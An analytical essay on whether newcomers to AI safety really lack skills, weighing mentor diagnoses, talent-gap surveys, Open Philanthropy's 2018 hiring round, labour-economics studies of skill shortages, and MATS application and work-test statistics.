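Mathematics made a large difference in interpretability and hardly any in control or capability evaluations. MATS writes that control streams weighted it strongly negatively, but its table shows a small positive weight. Soft skills helped applicants in control and apparently hurt them in capability evaluations. The weights are rough, because each model was fitted to about 330 applicants, of whom no more than 60 were ranked in any area, and MATS gives no margins of error. The differences in mathematics and soft skills look too big to be chance, but the difference in software engineering might be chance.

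These are preferences among applicants, not complaints about fellows. Still, a mentor is likely to notice when a newcomer lacks a skill that the mentor's own work needs. A course designer who talks mainly to interpretability mentors will probably hear that newcomers need more mathematics, while a colleague who talks to control mentors may hear about software engineering, even if both groups of mentors are describing the same newcomers.

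The data are much weaker evidence of differences between individual mentors. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares how each of 25 streams ranked its applicants with how the composite score ranked them. The correlations range from −0.60 to 0.88, which MATS takes as a sign that streams vary substantially in what they look for. But 18 of the 25 streams ranked fewer than ten applicants, and correlations from such short lists vary widely by chance. If every stream had the same weak relationship with the composite, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.4, close to the actual 0.42.

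### Not yet, can't or won't

Sometimes a mentor names a missing skill when no skill is missing. Hurrell (2016), in *Rethinking the soft skills deficit blame game*, interviewed 16 managers at two Scottish hotels and a geological services firm about gaps in soft skills such as teamwork and customer handling. A gap meant an employee was not fully proficient at the job.

At the first hotel, which he calls Fontainebleau, every manager reported gaps, affecting 25 to 30 percent of the staff in total. At the second, Oxygen, only the head chef reported any. Part of the difference came from how managers counted new recruits. Fontainebleau's managers included people who were still learning, even though they understood why those people weren't yet proficient. Oxygen's personnel manager also said some new employees needed to improve, but did not call this a gap because the recruits needed time to adjust.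 Staff turnover was much higher at Fontainebleau, so it would have had more recruits to count.

Other managers changed their minds as they talked. Oxygen's front office manager first said that three of his 19 staff needed to improve their customer handling and appearance. On reflection, he decided that all of them were proficient except one, who didn't always follow the hotel's rules on appearance. A senior scientist at the geological firm said that teamwork most needed improvement, but that everyone was still fully proficient. In a later article, Hurrell explained that some managers compare their staff with the basic requirements of the job and others with an ideal worker.

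Most of the hotel managers had also seen employees' soft skills get worse over time, and attributed this to causes such as boredom and low motivation. Oxygen's personnel manager distinguished "I can't do" from "I won't do", and said that a particularly hard job or a bad week could lead to "I can't do". Managers at Fontainebleau more often blamed the employee, and one said that people get lazy. But a Fontainebleau employee described working short-staffed, without breaks, until she was too worn out to give good service, and a receptionist said the scripted conversations made her feel like a robot.

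Hurrell had suspected that employees at Fontainebleau, the hotel with the worst skills gaps, were holding back skills because they were unhappy there. His survey didn't support this. Only 22 percent of Fontainebleau's staff replied, but those who did were no less satisfied or committed than staff at the other workplaces. In a summary for LSE Business Review, he attributed the hotel's gaps largely to less effective personnel policies.

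Sixteen managers are too few to show how common this is, and serving hotel guests is not much like alignment research. But the same ambiguity arises whenever someone asks a supervisor what people lack. Almost everyone in a three-month fellowship is a new recruit, so a mentor who reports in the fourth week that a fellow can't navigate the codebase may only be describing how long it takes to learn one.

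Fellows can also have a skill and good reasons not to use it. One MATS mentor has observed that fellows' careers benefit most from projects with something to show at the end, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking carefully. A fellow who picks a small, safe question that will yield a paper may know that it isn't the most important one. To a mentor this would look like poor research taste, but lessons in choosing questions wouldn't fix it. The MATS mentor chose people for his next cohort who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce anything.

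### What experts no longer notice

Experience can make it harder to see what a beginner needs. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take to do a complex task. The experts underestimated the time and predicted it less accurately than people with intermediate experience did. Techniques meant to correct the underestimates did not help the experts much.

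In *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers* (2003), Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino found that trainee teachers who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that algebra students must master equations before they can solve word problems. Students' results didn't follow that order. The trainees seem to have confused how mathematicians organise the subject with how beginners learn it.

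Mentors in alignment could make a similar mistake, though neither study involved researchers or asked experts to explain why a particular person had failed. An experienced researcher who sees a surprisingly good result may check for a bug almost without thinking. If a fellow builds three weeks of work on such a result without checking it, the mentor may blame poor judgment, when the fellow actually lacked a habit that the mentor has forgotten learning. Mentors may also fail to mention abilities they no longer think of as skills, such as knowing when to stop reading and run an experiment. If Hinds's result carries over to alignment, someone who finished a fellowship a year or two ago may be a better person to ask about these habits and skills than the most senior researcher available.

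### Making a diagnosis more credible

A mentor's diagnosis is more useful if it comes with a description of what happened. Other people can't check "She has no research taste", but they can compare "She spent three weeks on an experiment whose result would not have changed what we did next" with her notes and suggest different explanations. Perhaps the mentor proposed the experiment, or changed the aim of the project halfway through.

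Comparisons also help. If two fellows had the same mentor, computing budget and starting question, and only one got stuck, the mentor's instructions are less likely to be the cause. Comparing the same fellow's work on different tasks can be even more useful. Someone who writes good code for a small experiment but makes no progress in a large shared codebase probably doesn't need a general programming course.

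The best evidence that a mentor has named the right skill is a remedy that worked. If a mentor thinks the problem is taste, they can give the fellow a well-chosen question and see whether the fellow does well. Suppose the fellow has an 80 percent chance of doing well if the problem is taste and a 30 percent chance if it is something else. A mentor who starts out undecided should raise their probability that the problem is taste from 50 to 73 percent after a success, or lower it to 22 percent after a failure.

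A fellow who improves after a mentor's remedy might have improved anyway, because people usually get help when things are at their worst. If the quality of a fellow's work in one week correlates at 0.5 with the next, a fellow who is two standard deviations below average this week will on average be only one below next week, even without help. A mentor can guard against this by writing down the diagnosis before trying the remedy and then watching for a month. The evidence would be stronger still if the same remedy helped several fellows with the same problem and did little for fellows with a different one.

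## Why do organisations report shortages while turning strong applicants away?

Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Several of its organisations also work on AI safety. In 2017 and 2018 their leaders reported that good staff were scarce and extremely valuable, yet the organisations hired slowly and turned away people who seemed well qualified.

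The first survey appeared in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017). It had 38 respondents, most of whom took part at a leaders' meeting in Oakland. They said how much money they would need that day to make up for a typical recent hire not having been available, to them or anyone else, for another three years. The median answer was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. The average for a senior hire was $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one extreme answer. Respondents also rated how much shortages of talent and funding held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Talent scored 2.5 and funding 1.2.

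The ratings rose to 2.8 and 1.5 in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The 37 respondents included people from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Their organisations would usually give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to get the right junior person three years earlier, and over a million for the right senior person.

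80,000 Hours had doubts about figures such as the $250,000 value that an organisation might place on a junior employee, but it also explained why they could be roughly right even if organisations turn down many capable applicants.

### The last hire and the next one

The leaders were valuing people whom they had already found, trained and come to trust. 80,000 Hours warned that their answers therefore overestimate what one more hire is worth. Suppose a successful hire is worth $1 million to an organisation, a failed one costs it $200,000, and finding and training either of them takes up $150,000 worth of senior staff's time. If 30 percent of new hires succeed, the expected value of the next one is

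0.3 × $1,000,000 − 0.7 × $200,000 − $150,000 = $10,000

With these invented numbers, a leader could truthfully say the last hire was worth a million dollars and still have almost no reason to hire again.

A high figure can also mean that an organisation has little use for more money. If an extra dollar does only a quarter as much good there as elsewhere, the leader will want four times as much money in exchange for the same employee. Passing the money on to another charity would avoid this, but 80,000 Hours suspected many respondents hadn't thought of it.

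Small organisations also have limits on how fast they can grow. New staff need training and can't take on high-stakes work until colleagues trust them, and one bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. An organisation with room for two new people a year will care a great deal about getting the best two, but will have no place for the tenth-best applicant, however capable.

80,000 Hours thought that many people had answered its surveys quickly and by instinct. On one of the trickier questions in 2017, many wrote 1/x where they meant x. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to both surveys saying that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that it was much more useful to name the specific skills that limit work on particular problems. It later wrote that mistakes were probably inflating the dollar figures, and advised people not to rely on them when choosing a career.

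Even when a survey asks about specific skills, respondents may name ones they don't intend to hire for. In a 2018 survey, 23 respondents said the movement as a whole would need more government and policy experts over the next five years, but only seven said their own organisation would. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the others wanted these experts to join governments, work at outside organisations or found new ones. A newcomer who studied policy because of the survey would have found few jobs at the respondents' own organisations.

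Organisations' needs also changed faster than most people can retrain. In a year, the number of respondents who said their own organisation needed operations staff, who handle things like budgets, offices and hiring, doubled from 10 to 20. Web developers were in significant demand in 2016 but near the bottom of the list in 2017.

### Open Philanthropy's hiring round

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, has published the best public account of a single hiring round. In February 2018 it advertised for generalist research analysts to do work such as evaluating past grants and examining the assumptions behind its choice of causes. It hired five people, although Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* reports that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims.

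Open Philanthropy first put applicants through a résumé screen, three paid work tests done remotely, and an interview. It then invited 17 people to a three-month trial in its office, and 12 took part, starting in September 2018. It hired four of them, and it hired a fifth person without a trial because their work tests were outstanding. Fewer than 1 percent of applicants explicitly withdrew.

Muehlhauser concluded that the available talent was strong but that Open Philanthropy was poor at assessing and using it. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show people and too few training materials. Its staff hadn't yet worked out what some of the jobs should look like.

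They also found it hard to tell who would be good at the work, and in most cases didn't feel they had a good idea of a candidate's fit until about two months into the trial. One work test, which simulated evaluating a grant, may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Others, borrowed from the charity evaluator GiveWell, seemed fairer and more reliable but were less relevant to the job.

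Trials on this scale are expensive. Open Philanthropy paid trialists a salary and offered three months' severance to anyone who didn't get a job. If all eight trialists it didn't hire took the severance, it spent 60 months of pay to find four employees, or 15 months each, not counting staff time spent supervising and judging the trialists. Trialists also found the programme more stressful than the organisers had realised, and Muehlhauser did not expect to run another that size soon.

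Rejection in a round like this is weak evidence of an applicant's ability. Suppose 40 of the hundred strong applicants could have done the job well, and all five hires came from those 40. Then 35 of the 95 whom Open Philanthropy rejected could also have done it well, so a strong applicant who is rejected should lower their estimate of the chance that they could do the job well only from 40 to about 37 percent. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the applicants he could not hire might excel at Open Philanthropy in future.

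Muehlhauser mainly blamed his own organisation's lack of preparation, but he still ended with advice for people who wanted to become stronger candidates, such as practising rough numerical estimates and learning to evaluate published studies. He cautioned that this might not be worth their time. A reader who saw only the advice could easily mistake it for a list of what the applicants had lacked.

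Of the 58 people who performed best on Open Philanthropy's work tests, 90 percent had heard of the job through several sources in its existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach. Markers graded the tests blind, so favouritism is unlikely to explain this. The networks may have contained better candidates, or people in them may already have known the ideas that earned marks on the grant test.

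### When supervisors are scarce

Muehlhauser's organisation was short of training materials and good tests. The organisations Teichman interviewed were mainly short of supervisors. According to MATS, each senior researcher can guide only a limited number of juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so money alone doesn't let an organisation take on more juniors.

Suppose an organisation has one senior researcher with six hours a week for supervision. One applicant, Anna, does excellent work but needs all six hours. Three others each get half as much done but need only two hours each. The organisation will achieve more by hiring the three, so it rejects Anna and tells her it is looking for someone more independent. If it had the money for another salary and a second senior researcher with six free hours, it would hire Anna too, with exactly the skills she has now.

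Anna could have got the job if she had been more independent or if the organisation had offered more supervision. A manager who is asked what applicants lack will honestly mention only independence, and a course designer will record that as a weakness in newcomers. It would be better to ask what would have to change for the organisation to hire the best person it turned down last year.

Teaching independence could create places, because if every newcomer needed half as much supervision, the same senior staff could take on twice as many people. Teaching most other skills would mainly raise the standard for getting in, without adding places. With ten places and 100 applicants, an organisation that ranks people perfectly takes the top tenth. If the number of applicants doubles and the distribution of ability stays the same, it takes the top twentieth, and the cutoff moves from 1.28 to 1.64 standard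 deviations above the average. Applicants between those two cutoffs would have got in the year before, but now seem to have a skill gap.

AI tools may increase the need for supervision. Interviewees told MATS that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically and end up with tangled code that someone has to rewrite, while experienced engineers notice and correct bad design. A junior who produces code three times as fast may need more of a senior colleague's time, even if the junior is as skilled as last year's recruits.

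Besides limits on supervision, internal headcount rules stopped some larger organisations from taking on more people when they clearly had the capacity to do so, and skills courses for newcomers won't change those rules.

Some organisations suggested four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many candidates. But from Open Philanthropy's experience, Muehlhauser doubted that it could get a good idea of even its late-stage candidates' fit much sooner than four to six weeks into a trial. Its work was unusually ill-defined, though, and a team with an established codebase and plenty of finished projects might learn faster.

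### An applicant's complaint

In a 2026 forum post, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, an applicant called Nicolae asked why strong candidates still struggled to find jobs. Every role on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. He wondered why organisations didn't create more jobs if the problems were so urgent and many of the organisations had money.

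Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two reasons. Applicants often have great credentials but aren't quite right for roles that require a particular set of skills and a lot of background knowledge about effective altruism or AI safety. And even if a problem needs more people, the organisations working on it may not have enough management capacity to take them on. Barnes thought Nicolae was underestimating how hard it is to coordinate a larger staff.

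Nicolae replied that the first reason just describes a competitive market. An employer with 300 good applicants will pick the one who can deliver fastest with the least supervision, and won't wait for somebody who could be great after a few months of training. On the second reason, he asked why more money doesn't go into middle managers and training if management limits hiring. He contrasted these organisations with technology companies, which hired aggressively during the pandemic and accepted people who weren't a perfect fit.

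Barnes's two reasons overlap. Background knowledge matters so much partly because people who lack it take up a manager's time. Nicolae's proposal would therefore help with both, but slowly, because new managers also need experience and somebody to guide them while they get it.

Another commenter suggested a quicker source of managers, which was experienced people from outside effective altruism. Based on conversations with mid-career professionals, the commenter argued that organisations overvalue experience within the movement, so someone with a couple of years in it can beat a candidate who has held much more responsibility elsewhere. If this is common, organisations are causing some of the management shortage themselves. But the commenter had mostly heard the candidates' side, and some of the rejected managers may have been unsuitable for other reasons.

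Other readers objected to the burden on applicants. One argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably worse. That depends on how well employers can judge applicants. If abilities are normally distributed and the employer ranks people perfectly, the best of 300 applicants will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations better than the best of 30. If the employer's scores correlate with ability at only 0.5, the advantage shrinks to about 0.4. That could still matter for a research lead, but it requires 270 more applications, most of which will waste the applicants' time.

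Another reader compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement was accurate about the tacos, but people who drove across town will still be annoyed. The reader suggested that the advertisement say there are only 50. An AI safety organisation could similarly publish the number of applicants for each place beside its statement that it needs more people.

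### What publishers gain

Organisations that publish reports on what newcomers lack usually have a stake in the answer. In both its surveys, 80,000 Hours invited readers to talk to its advisers about jobs at the organisations surveyed, and three of its own staff answered each survey.

The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot wanted people who could lead work independently. But in its post about hiring, BlueDot says a lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field, and presents its own 30-hour course as a way to get that context. This makes more sense for someone who has led engineering teams for years and knows little about AI risk than for a recent graduate, who can't gain a track record from 30 hours of study. BlueDot also says that AI safety organisations see the course as a strong signal of motivation, but quotes none of the hiring managers on this.

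MATS wrote in its report that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring because they let organisations observe people for longer. This is probably true, and it also gives donors a good reason to fund MATS, which ended the report by inviting donations for its summer 2026 programme and beyond.

Employers gain when others pay for training. Donors fund much of MATS's work, and an AI company that hires a MATS fellow gets someone it didn't have to train, although some of its staff may have spent time mentoring. Newcomers who live on their savings while they prepare are also paying for training, and they risk not getting a job afterwards.

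An organisation can save money by hiring only researchers who can already work alone, but this depends on others continuing to train people. If every organisation does this, newcomers will have nowhere to learn to work alone, and in a few years employers will have helped to cause a real shortage of people experienced enough to supervise the next group.

### The case against American employers

In *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages and Skill Mismatches* (2014), the economist Peter Cappelli makes this argument about the United States as a whole. He examined reports, many from business associations and consultants, that American workers lacked skills. He found very little evidence for these claims and a good deal against them. If employers couldn't find enough skilled workers, they should have been offering higher wages, but wages showed no upward pressure. Complaints had increased after the 2008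 recession, when job seekers far outnumbered jobs. If anything, the average worker had more education than their job required.

Many of the surveys behind the complaints were poor. In surveys by the staffing firm Manpower, the share of American employers who had difficulty filling jobs rose from 14 percent in 2010 to 52 percent in 2011, though the labour market had barely changed. The hardest jobs to fill included labouring and driving. Almost 20 percent of employers said applicants would not accept the pay offered, but only 5 percent planned to raise it. Among 41 countries, the United States ranked fourth for employers' complaints and Britain fourth from the bottom, though the two had almost the same unemployment rate.

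Cappelli gave several explanations. Some complaints were probably lobbying, for example by technology companies that wanted more visas for foreign workers. Consultants had a reason to publicise problems they could offer to solve. Employers also find it easier to blame candidates than to admit that their own pay or training is inadequate. In a survey by an association of corporate trainers, the three most common explanations for missing skills were all management decisions, such as a change of strategy or cuts to training, and weak applicants came fourth.

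He also thought hiring really had become harder for some employers. They promoted fewer people from within and trained less, so they had to find outsiders who already had exactly the right experience. Young American workers received about two and a half weeks of training a year in 1979. In a 2011 survey, only 21 percent of employees had received any formal training from an employer in the previous five years. When Cappelli looked at one day's online advertisements for operators of computer-controlled machine tools, every job had at least one requirement that none of the others had.

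Employers wanted work experience above all, even from students who had never had a full-time job. Schools can't easily provide it, and Cappelli worried that nobody would give young people their first experience. Newcomers to AI safety similarly need a record of independent research to get a job, but they can hardly build one without a supervisor.

In other ways the comparison fits less well. METR was offering up to $503,000 in 2026, so it is hardly refusing to raise pay. MATS and Anthropic have both invited people with no background in machine learning, as employers might if they were short of people. These actions are better signs of a shortage than complaints are, because they require organisations to give something up. But METR's high pay doesn't show that beginners are scarce, since METR may be competing with AI companies for a small number of experienced researchers.

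Cappelli's opponents have pointed out that the sceptics have sponsors too. A think tank that disputed the shortage of engineers got some of its money from labour unions, which want higher wages. Technology employers supported the think tank that published a rebuttal. We can't tell which report was right from who paid for it.

### Shortages reported by personnel departments

Interests can also affect reports within a single organisation. Watson, Webb and Johnson (2006), in *Influence costs and the reporting of skill deficiencies*, asked whether British personnel departments exploited how vague the idea of a skill shortage is. According to Hurrell, they found that personnel specialists reported more shortages and fewer gaps than other managers. This fitted their hypothesis that the specialists might shape reports for their own purposes, for instance to justify recruitment and training budgets.

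The two kinds of report might differ because gaps among existing staff reflect badly on the department that chose and trained them, whereas a shortage of good applicants can be blamed on outside conditions and used to justify spending more on recruitment.

Personnel specialists and line managers may also give different reports because each group is honestly describing what it knows. Personnel specialists deal with vacancies all the time but rarely see employees at work, while line managers see them every day. Researchers could separate the explanations by promising respondents that their employer will never see the answers. If the specialists were exaggerating to protect their budgets, this promise should make their reports more like those of other managers.

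Personnel specialists, or people in similar roles, answer Britain's main survey of employers' skill needs. In 2015 it covered more than 90,000 workplaces, of which 6 percent reported a shortage and 14 percent a gap. If specialists overreport shortages and underreport gaps, the true figures are further apart than these.

Fellowships have good reason to say that applicants to the field lack skills, because this helps them persuade donors to pay for training, but little reason to publicise what their own fellows still lack at the end. Employers who hire former fellows are better placed to report those remaining gaps, particularly if they also hire people who never did a fellowship.

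### Shortages that are real

When researchers measure hiring directly, they confirm some complaints about missing skills. *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing* (Weaver and Osterman, 2013) reports a nationally representative survey of American factories that counted vacancies for core production workers lasting at least three months. Usable answers came from 903 plants, a response rate of 35.7 percent. About 24 percent of plants had such a vacancy, and in 16 percent these vacancies equalled more than 5 percent of the core workforce. In a survey for the manufacturers' own association, 74 percent had said that a lack of skilled production workers was seriously hurting their business.

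Even 24 percent is an upper limit on the share of plants with a skill shortage, because a job can also stay open when the pay is low or the employer is waiting for somebody extraordinary. Still, plants that needed more advanced mathematics were about ten percentage points more likely to have a long vacancy, and those that needed advanced reading were about nine points more likely. The effect was similar for plants that required a skill no other local employer asked for. Demand for computer skills made no difference, and high-tech plants had no more trouble filling jobs than others.

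In the final version of the study, Weaver and Osterman (2017) stress these highly specialised skills and suggest that employers and workers may be failing to communicate and coordinate. Workers can't prepare for a requirement unique to one factory unless the employer tells them about it or trains them. The same could be true of a small AI safety organisation that wants someone who understands both current AI and how a particular ministry works.

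Weaver later ran similar surveys of computer help desks and clinical laboratories. In *The Myth of the Skills Gap* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he reported that 15 percent of the help desks and just over a quarter of the laboratories had long vacancies. Many of the laboratory jobs were on the night shift, which suggests that the pay was too low for the hours. But laboratories without a training institution nearby had more difficulty hiring, which supports the trainers' case. Most soft skills did not predict hiring problems, but the ability to start new tasks without guidance from management sometimes did. That ability is close to the independence that AI safety organisations say they can't find.

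*Skills Gaps*, a review for the US Congress by Donovan, Stoll and colleagues (2022), describes cybersecurity as a generally accepted example of a skill shortage. It does so despite warning that industry groups that want public money for training may have an incentive to describe any hiring problem as a skill shortage. Cybersecurity vacancies took an average of 50 days to fill, compared with 41 for information technology as a whole, and advertised salaries were 16 percent higher. The field changes quickly, and employers often ask for certificates that only experienced people can get. AI safety is like cybersecurity in both respects, so a real shortage of experienced people would not be surprising. It would help to know how long AI safety vacancies stay open and whether employers respond by raising the pay, lowering the requirements or giving up.

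### How much an interest should count

An employer's complaint about its applicants can be true even if the employer has a stake in blaming them, but the stake makes the complaint weaker evidence. Suppose such an employer blames its applicants 90 percent of the time when they are the problem, and 70 percent of the time when the real problem is its own lack of supervisors. If we start out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, its complaint should raise our belief that the applicants are the problem from 50 to 56 percent. An employer with nothing to gain might also blame applicants 90 percent of the time when they are the problem, but only 30 percent of the time when the problem is a lack of supervisors. The same complaint from that employer should raise our belief to 75 percent.

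With the same invented numbers, the first employer blames itself 10 percent of the time when applicants are the problem and 30 percent of the time when supervision is. If it blames itself, we should be 75 percent sure that supervision is the problem. This admission is quite informative because the employer has an interest in blaming applicants, which is also why its complaint was nearly worthless as evidence.

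Trainers also have an interest in judging correctly what employers want. A fellowship that teaches skills nobody wants will have trouble finding jobs for its fellows, and donors and future applicants will notice. This is a good reason to take MATS seriously on what employers want, but a weaker reason to believe that the training works, since a fellowship can also place its fellows by admitting people who would have found jobs anyway.

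MATS supplies mostly junior researchers, yet it reported a shortage of senior ones and passed on doubts about three-month projects like its own. 80,000 Hours, which wants people to consider these careers, put a notice on its own surveys saying they could mislead. Such statements are inconvenient for the organisations making them, so they deserve more weight than BlueDot's recommendation of its own course.

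Open Philanthropy's admission is probably the strongest example, though it partly served the organisation's interests, since praising the applicants was easy and kept the goodwill of people it might want to hire later. But the organisation also acted on what it had said, by paying contractors to help improve its work tests and starting to write the training materials its trialists had needed. It would have had much less reason to do either if it had thought the applicants were the problem.

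## What do application data and work tests show about newcomers?

Application records and test scores help check what mentors and hiring managers say, because they also cover people no mentor interviewed. The most detailed public data come from the unsigned MATS analyses of May 2026, and many of the results are AUCs.

An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. For example, a stream might rank two of five applicants. If those two scored 3.4 and 2.6 and the other three scored 3.0, 2.5 and 2.1, the ranked applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a ranked and an unranked applicant, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that places every success above every failure gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how many people succeed, so it can be high even if most high scorers fail.

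### Whom the streams chose

In summer 2026, 1,683 people applied to MATS's empirical track, and streams ranked 147 of them. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the composite score predicted which applicants were ranked with an AUC of 0.82 (95 percent interval 0.79 to 0.86) overall and 0.68 (0.63 to 0.72) among the 791 who reached Stage 3.

The first AUC is inflated, as MATS acknowledges, because it includes 892 people who never reached Stage 3, so streams had no chance to rank them. The two AUCs together imply that ranked applicants outscored those 892 in about 93 percent of pairs. MATS had used the same score to decide who advanced, so this mostly reflects its own selection rule. The second AUC, 0.68, is a better measure of whether streams agreed with the score. It means that a randomly chosen ranked applicant from Stage 3 has a higher composite than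 a randomly chosen unranked one about two times in three.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 Stage 3 applicants into ten groups by composite score. Streams ranked 38 percent of the top group, compared with 19 percent of the lowest group, 7 percent of the second lowest and 30 percent of the third lowest. MATS nevertheless writes that applicants in the bottom groups "essentially never get ranked", and suggests turning away everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile in future. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have excluded 32 of the 130 ranked applicants, about a quarter. Some of the 32 may have reached Stage 3 by a special route, but streams still chose to rank them.

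It is also hard to tell from these data which skills streams value most. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculates the weights that would best have predicted the streams' choices among 480 applicants with complete scores. Research skills would get 57 percent of the weight instead of 50, and mathematics 23 percent instead of 7. These weights had an AUC of 0.71 (0.64 to 0.78), compared with 0.67 (0.60 to 0.74) for the existing ones. Weighting all five skills equally did as well as the existing weights. Streams ranked only 65 of the 480 applicants, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

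BlueDot says that capable people entering the field mostly lack context. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests three rough measures of it. One counts the kinds of AI safety activity an applicant has taken part in, such as courses and research programmes. Another is how long they have been involved. The third compares the applicant's ranking of AI risks with a reference ranking. The table also gives results for MATS's two policy tracks, which have their own composites, from MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*

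| What predicts a stream's ranking? | Applicants | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of earlier AI safety activity | 2,203 | 0.53 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Length of involvement in AI safety | 1,235 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Agreement with the reference ranking of risks | 2,199 | 0.65 | 0.61–0.69 |
| Composite, policy and strategy | 445 | 0.71 | 0.58–0.81 |
| Composite, technical governance | 373 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
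| Writing test, both policy tracks | 82 | 0.53 | 0.38–0.69 |

Applicants who had taken part in more kinds of activity were hardly more likely to be ranked by a stream. Agreement with the reference ranking made more difference. Streams ranked 15 percent of the fifth of applicants who agreed with it most and 4 percent of the fifth who agreed least. This gives some support to BlueDot's claim, but not to its assumption that a course would fix the problem. The score also can't distinguish applicants who understand the arguments about AI risk from those who happen to share MATS's opinions. Only 82 people took the writing test, and the resulting interval is wide enough that the test could be useless or fairly good.

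### Good coders and good fellows

Rankings show whom mentors wanted before the work began. To find out whether the people selected did well, MATS has to compare application scores with mentors' later evaluations of fellows.

Applicants to MATS cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 took the same form of CodeSignal, a commercial programming test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The analysis doesn't give confidence intervals for the correlations, but we can calculate them from the sample sizes.

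| Cohort | AUC for admission (applicants) | 95% interval | Correlation with mentors' scores (fellows) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 (499) | 0.63–0.78 | −0.11 (57) | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 (894) | 0.63–0.76 | −0.18 (70) | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 (924) | 0.74–0.82 | 0.02 (71) | −0.21 to 0.25 |

The usual method converts the correlation r into a quantity z, whose sampling error is close to normal:

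z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For cohort 9.0, r is 0.022, z is also 0.022, and the standard error with 71 fellows is 1/√68, or 0.121. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives values of z from −0.216 to 0.260, or correlations from −0.21 to 0.25. (MATS used rank correlations, for which the correct intervals are slightly wider.) So "no correlation" here is consistent with anything from a modest negative relationship to a modest positive one, and a correlation of 0.25 would be useful in a selection test.

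The average correlation across the three cohorts, with more weight on the larger ones, is −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. It is therefore unlikely that fellows' coding scores had much of a positive relationship with mentors' ratings. Even for research execution, where good programming ought to help, the correlations were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04.

But the result covers only fellows, and range restriction probably makes the relationship look weaker among them than it would among all applicants. The result is also consistent with AI companies wanting very good software engineers, because the mentors judged three-month research projects rather than work on a company's main codebase.

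The admission figures also make the test look slightly more predictive than it is. MATS gave a score of 0 to anyone it thought had cheated, and it presumably admitted few of them. Reviewers could probably also see the scores, in which case the test predicted admission partly because reviewers used the scores. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that a different version of the test, used in summer 2026, predicted which of 676 Stage 3 applicants were ranked with an AUC of 0.61 (0.55 to 0.66). Adding the coding score to the composite improved the AUC by only 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04).

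MATS's analyst recommended dropping CodeSignal or giving it less weight from autumn 2026. The MATS admissions page for that cohort still lists coding tests among the possible evaluations but doesn't give their weight.

### Testing for research taste

MATS has tested applicants' research taste directly, so the results can be compared with the complaint that newcomers lack it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 Stage 3 applicants who evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a structured exercise.

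| Result | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

So 228 of the 393 takers, or 58 percent (53 to 63), met or exceeded expectations. This doesn't refute the complaint that newcomers have almost no research taste, because the share who pass depends on where MATS put the bar. If scores were normally distributed, the bar would be 0.2 standard deviations below the takers' average. An employer looking for somebody to lead a research programme might want a score 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which only about 26 of the takers would reach. MATS could then consider most of the takers good enough while the employer rejected nearly all of them.

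The 393 had also passed earlier stages. But their taste scores were almost unrelated to the composite used for most of the filtering (correlation 0.03, interval −0.07 to 0.13). If that is also true of all applicants, the filtering would have barely changed the average level of taste.

Only some streams had asked for the test. Applicants who took it had an average composite score of 2.68, compared with 2.25 for the 398 Stage 3 applicants who didn't, and streams ranked 26 percent of the takers and 11 percent of the others. The share of all Stage 3 applicants who would have met expectations could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of the 398 would have, to 79 percent, if all of them would have. The true share is probably much closer to the takers' 58 percent than to either extreme, but the data don't show whether it is higher or lower.

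Optional tests can also distort other results. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five scores, including taste and coding, put an applicant above the median. Streams ranked 16 of the 24 applicants above the median on all five (67 percent, interval 47 to 82) and 9 percent of those above it on none. Applicants couldn't be above the median on a test they hadn't taken, so the count partly measures whether they applied to streams that asked for the taste test. Applicants to those streams did better anyway.

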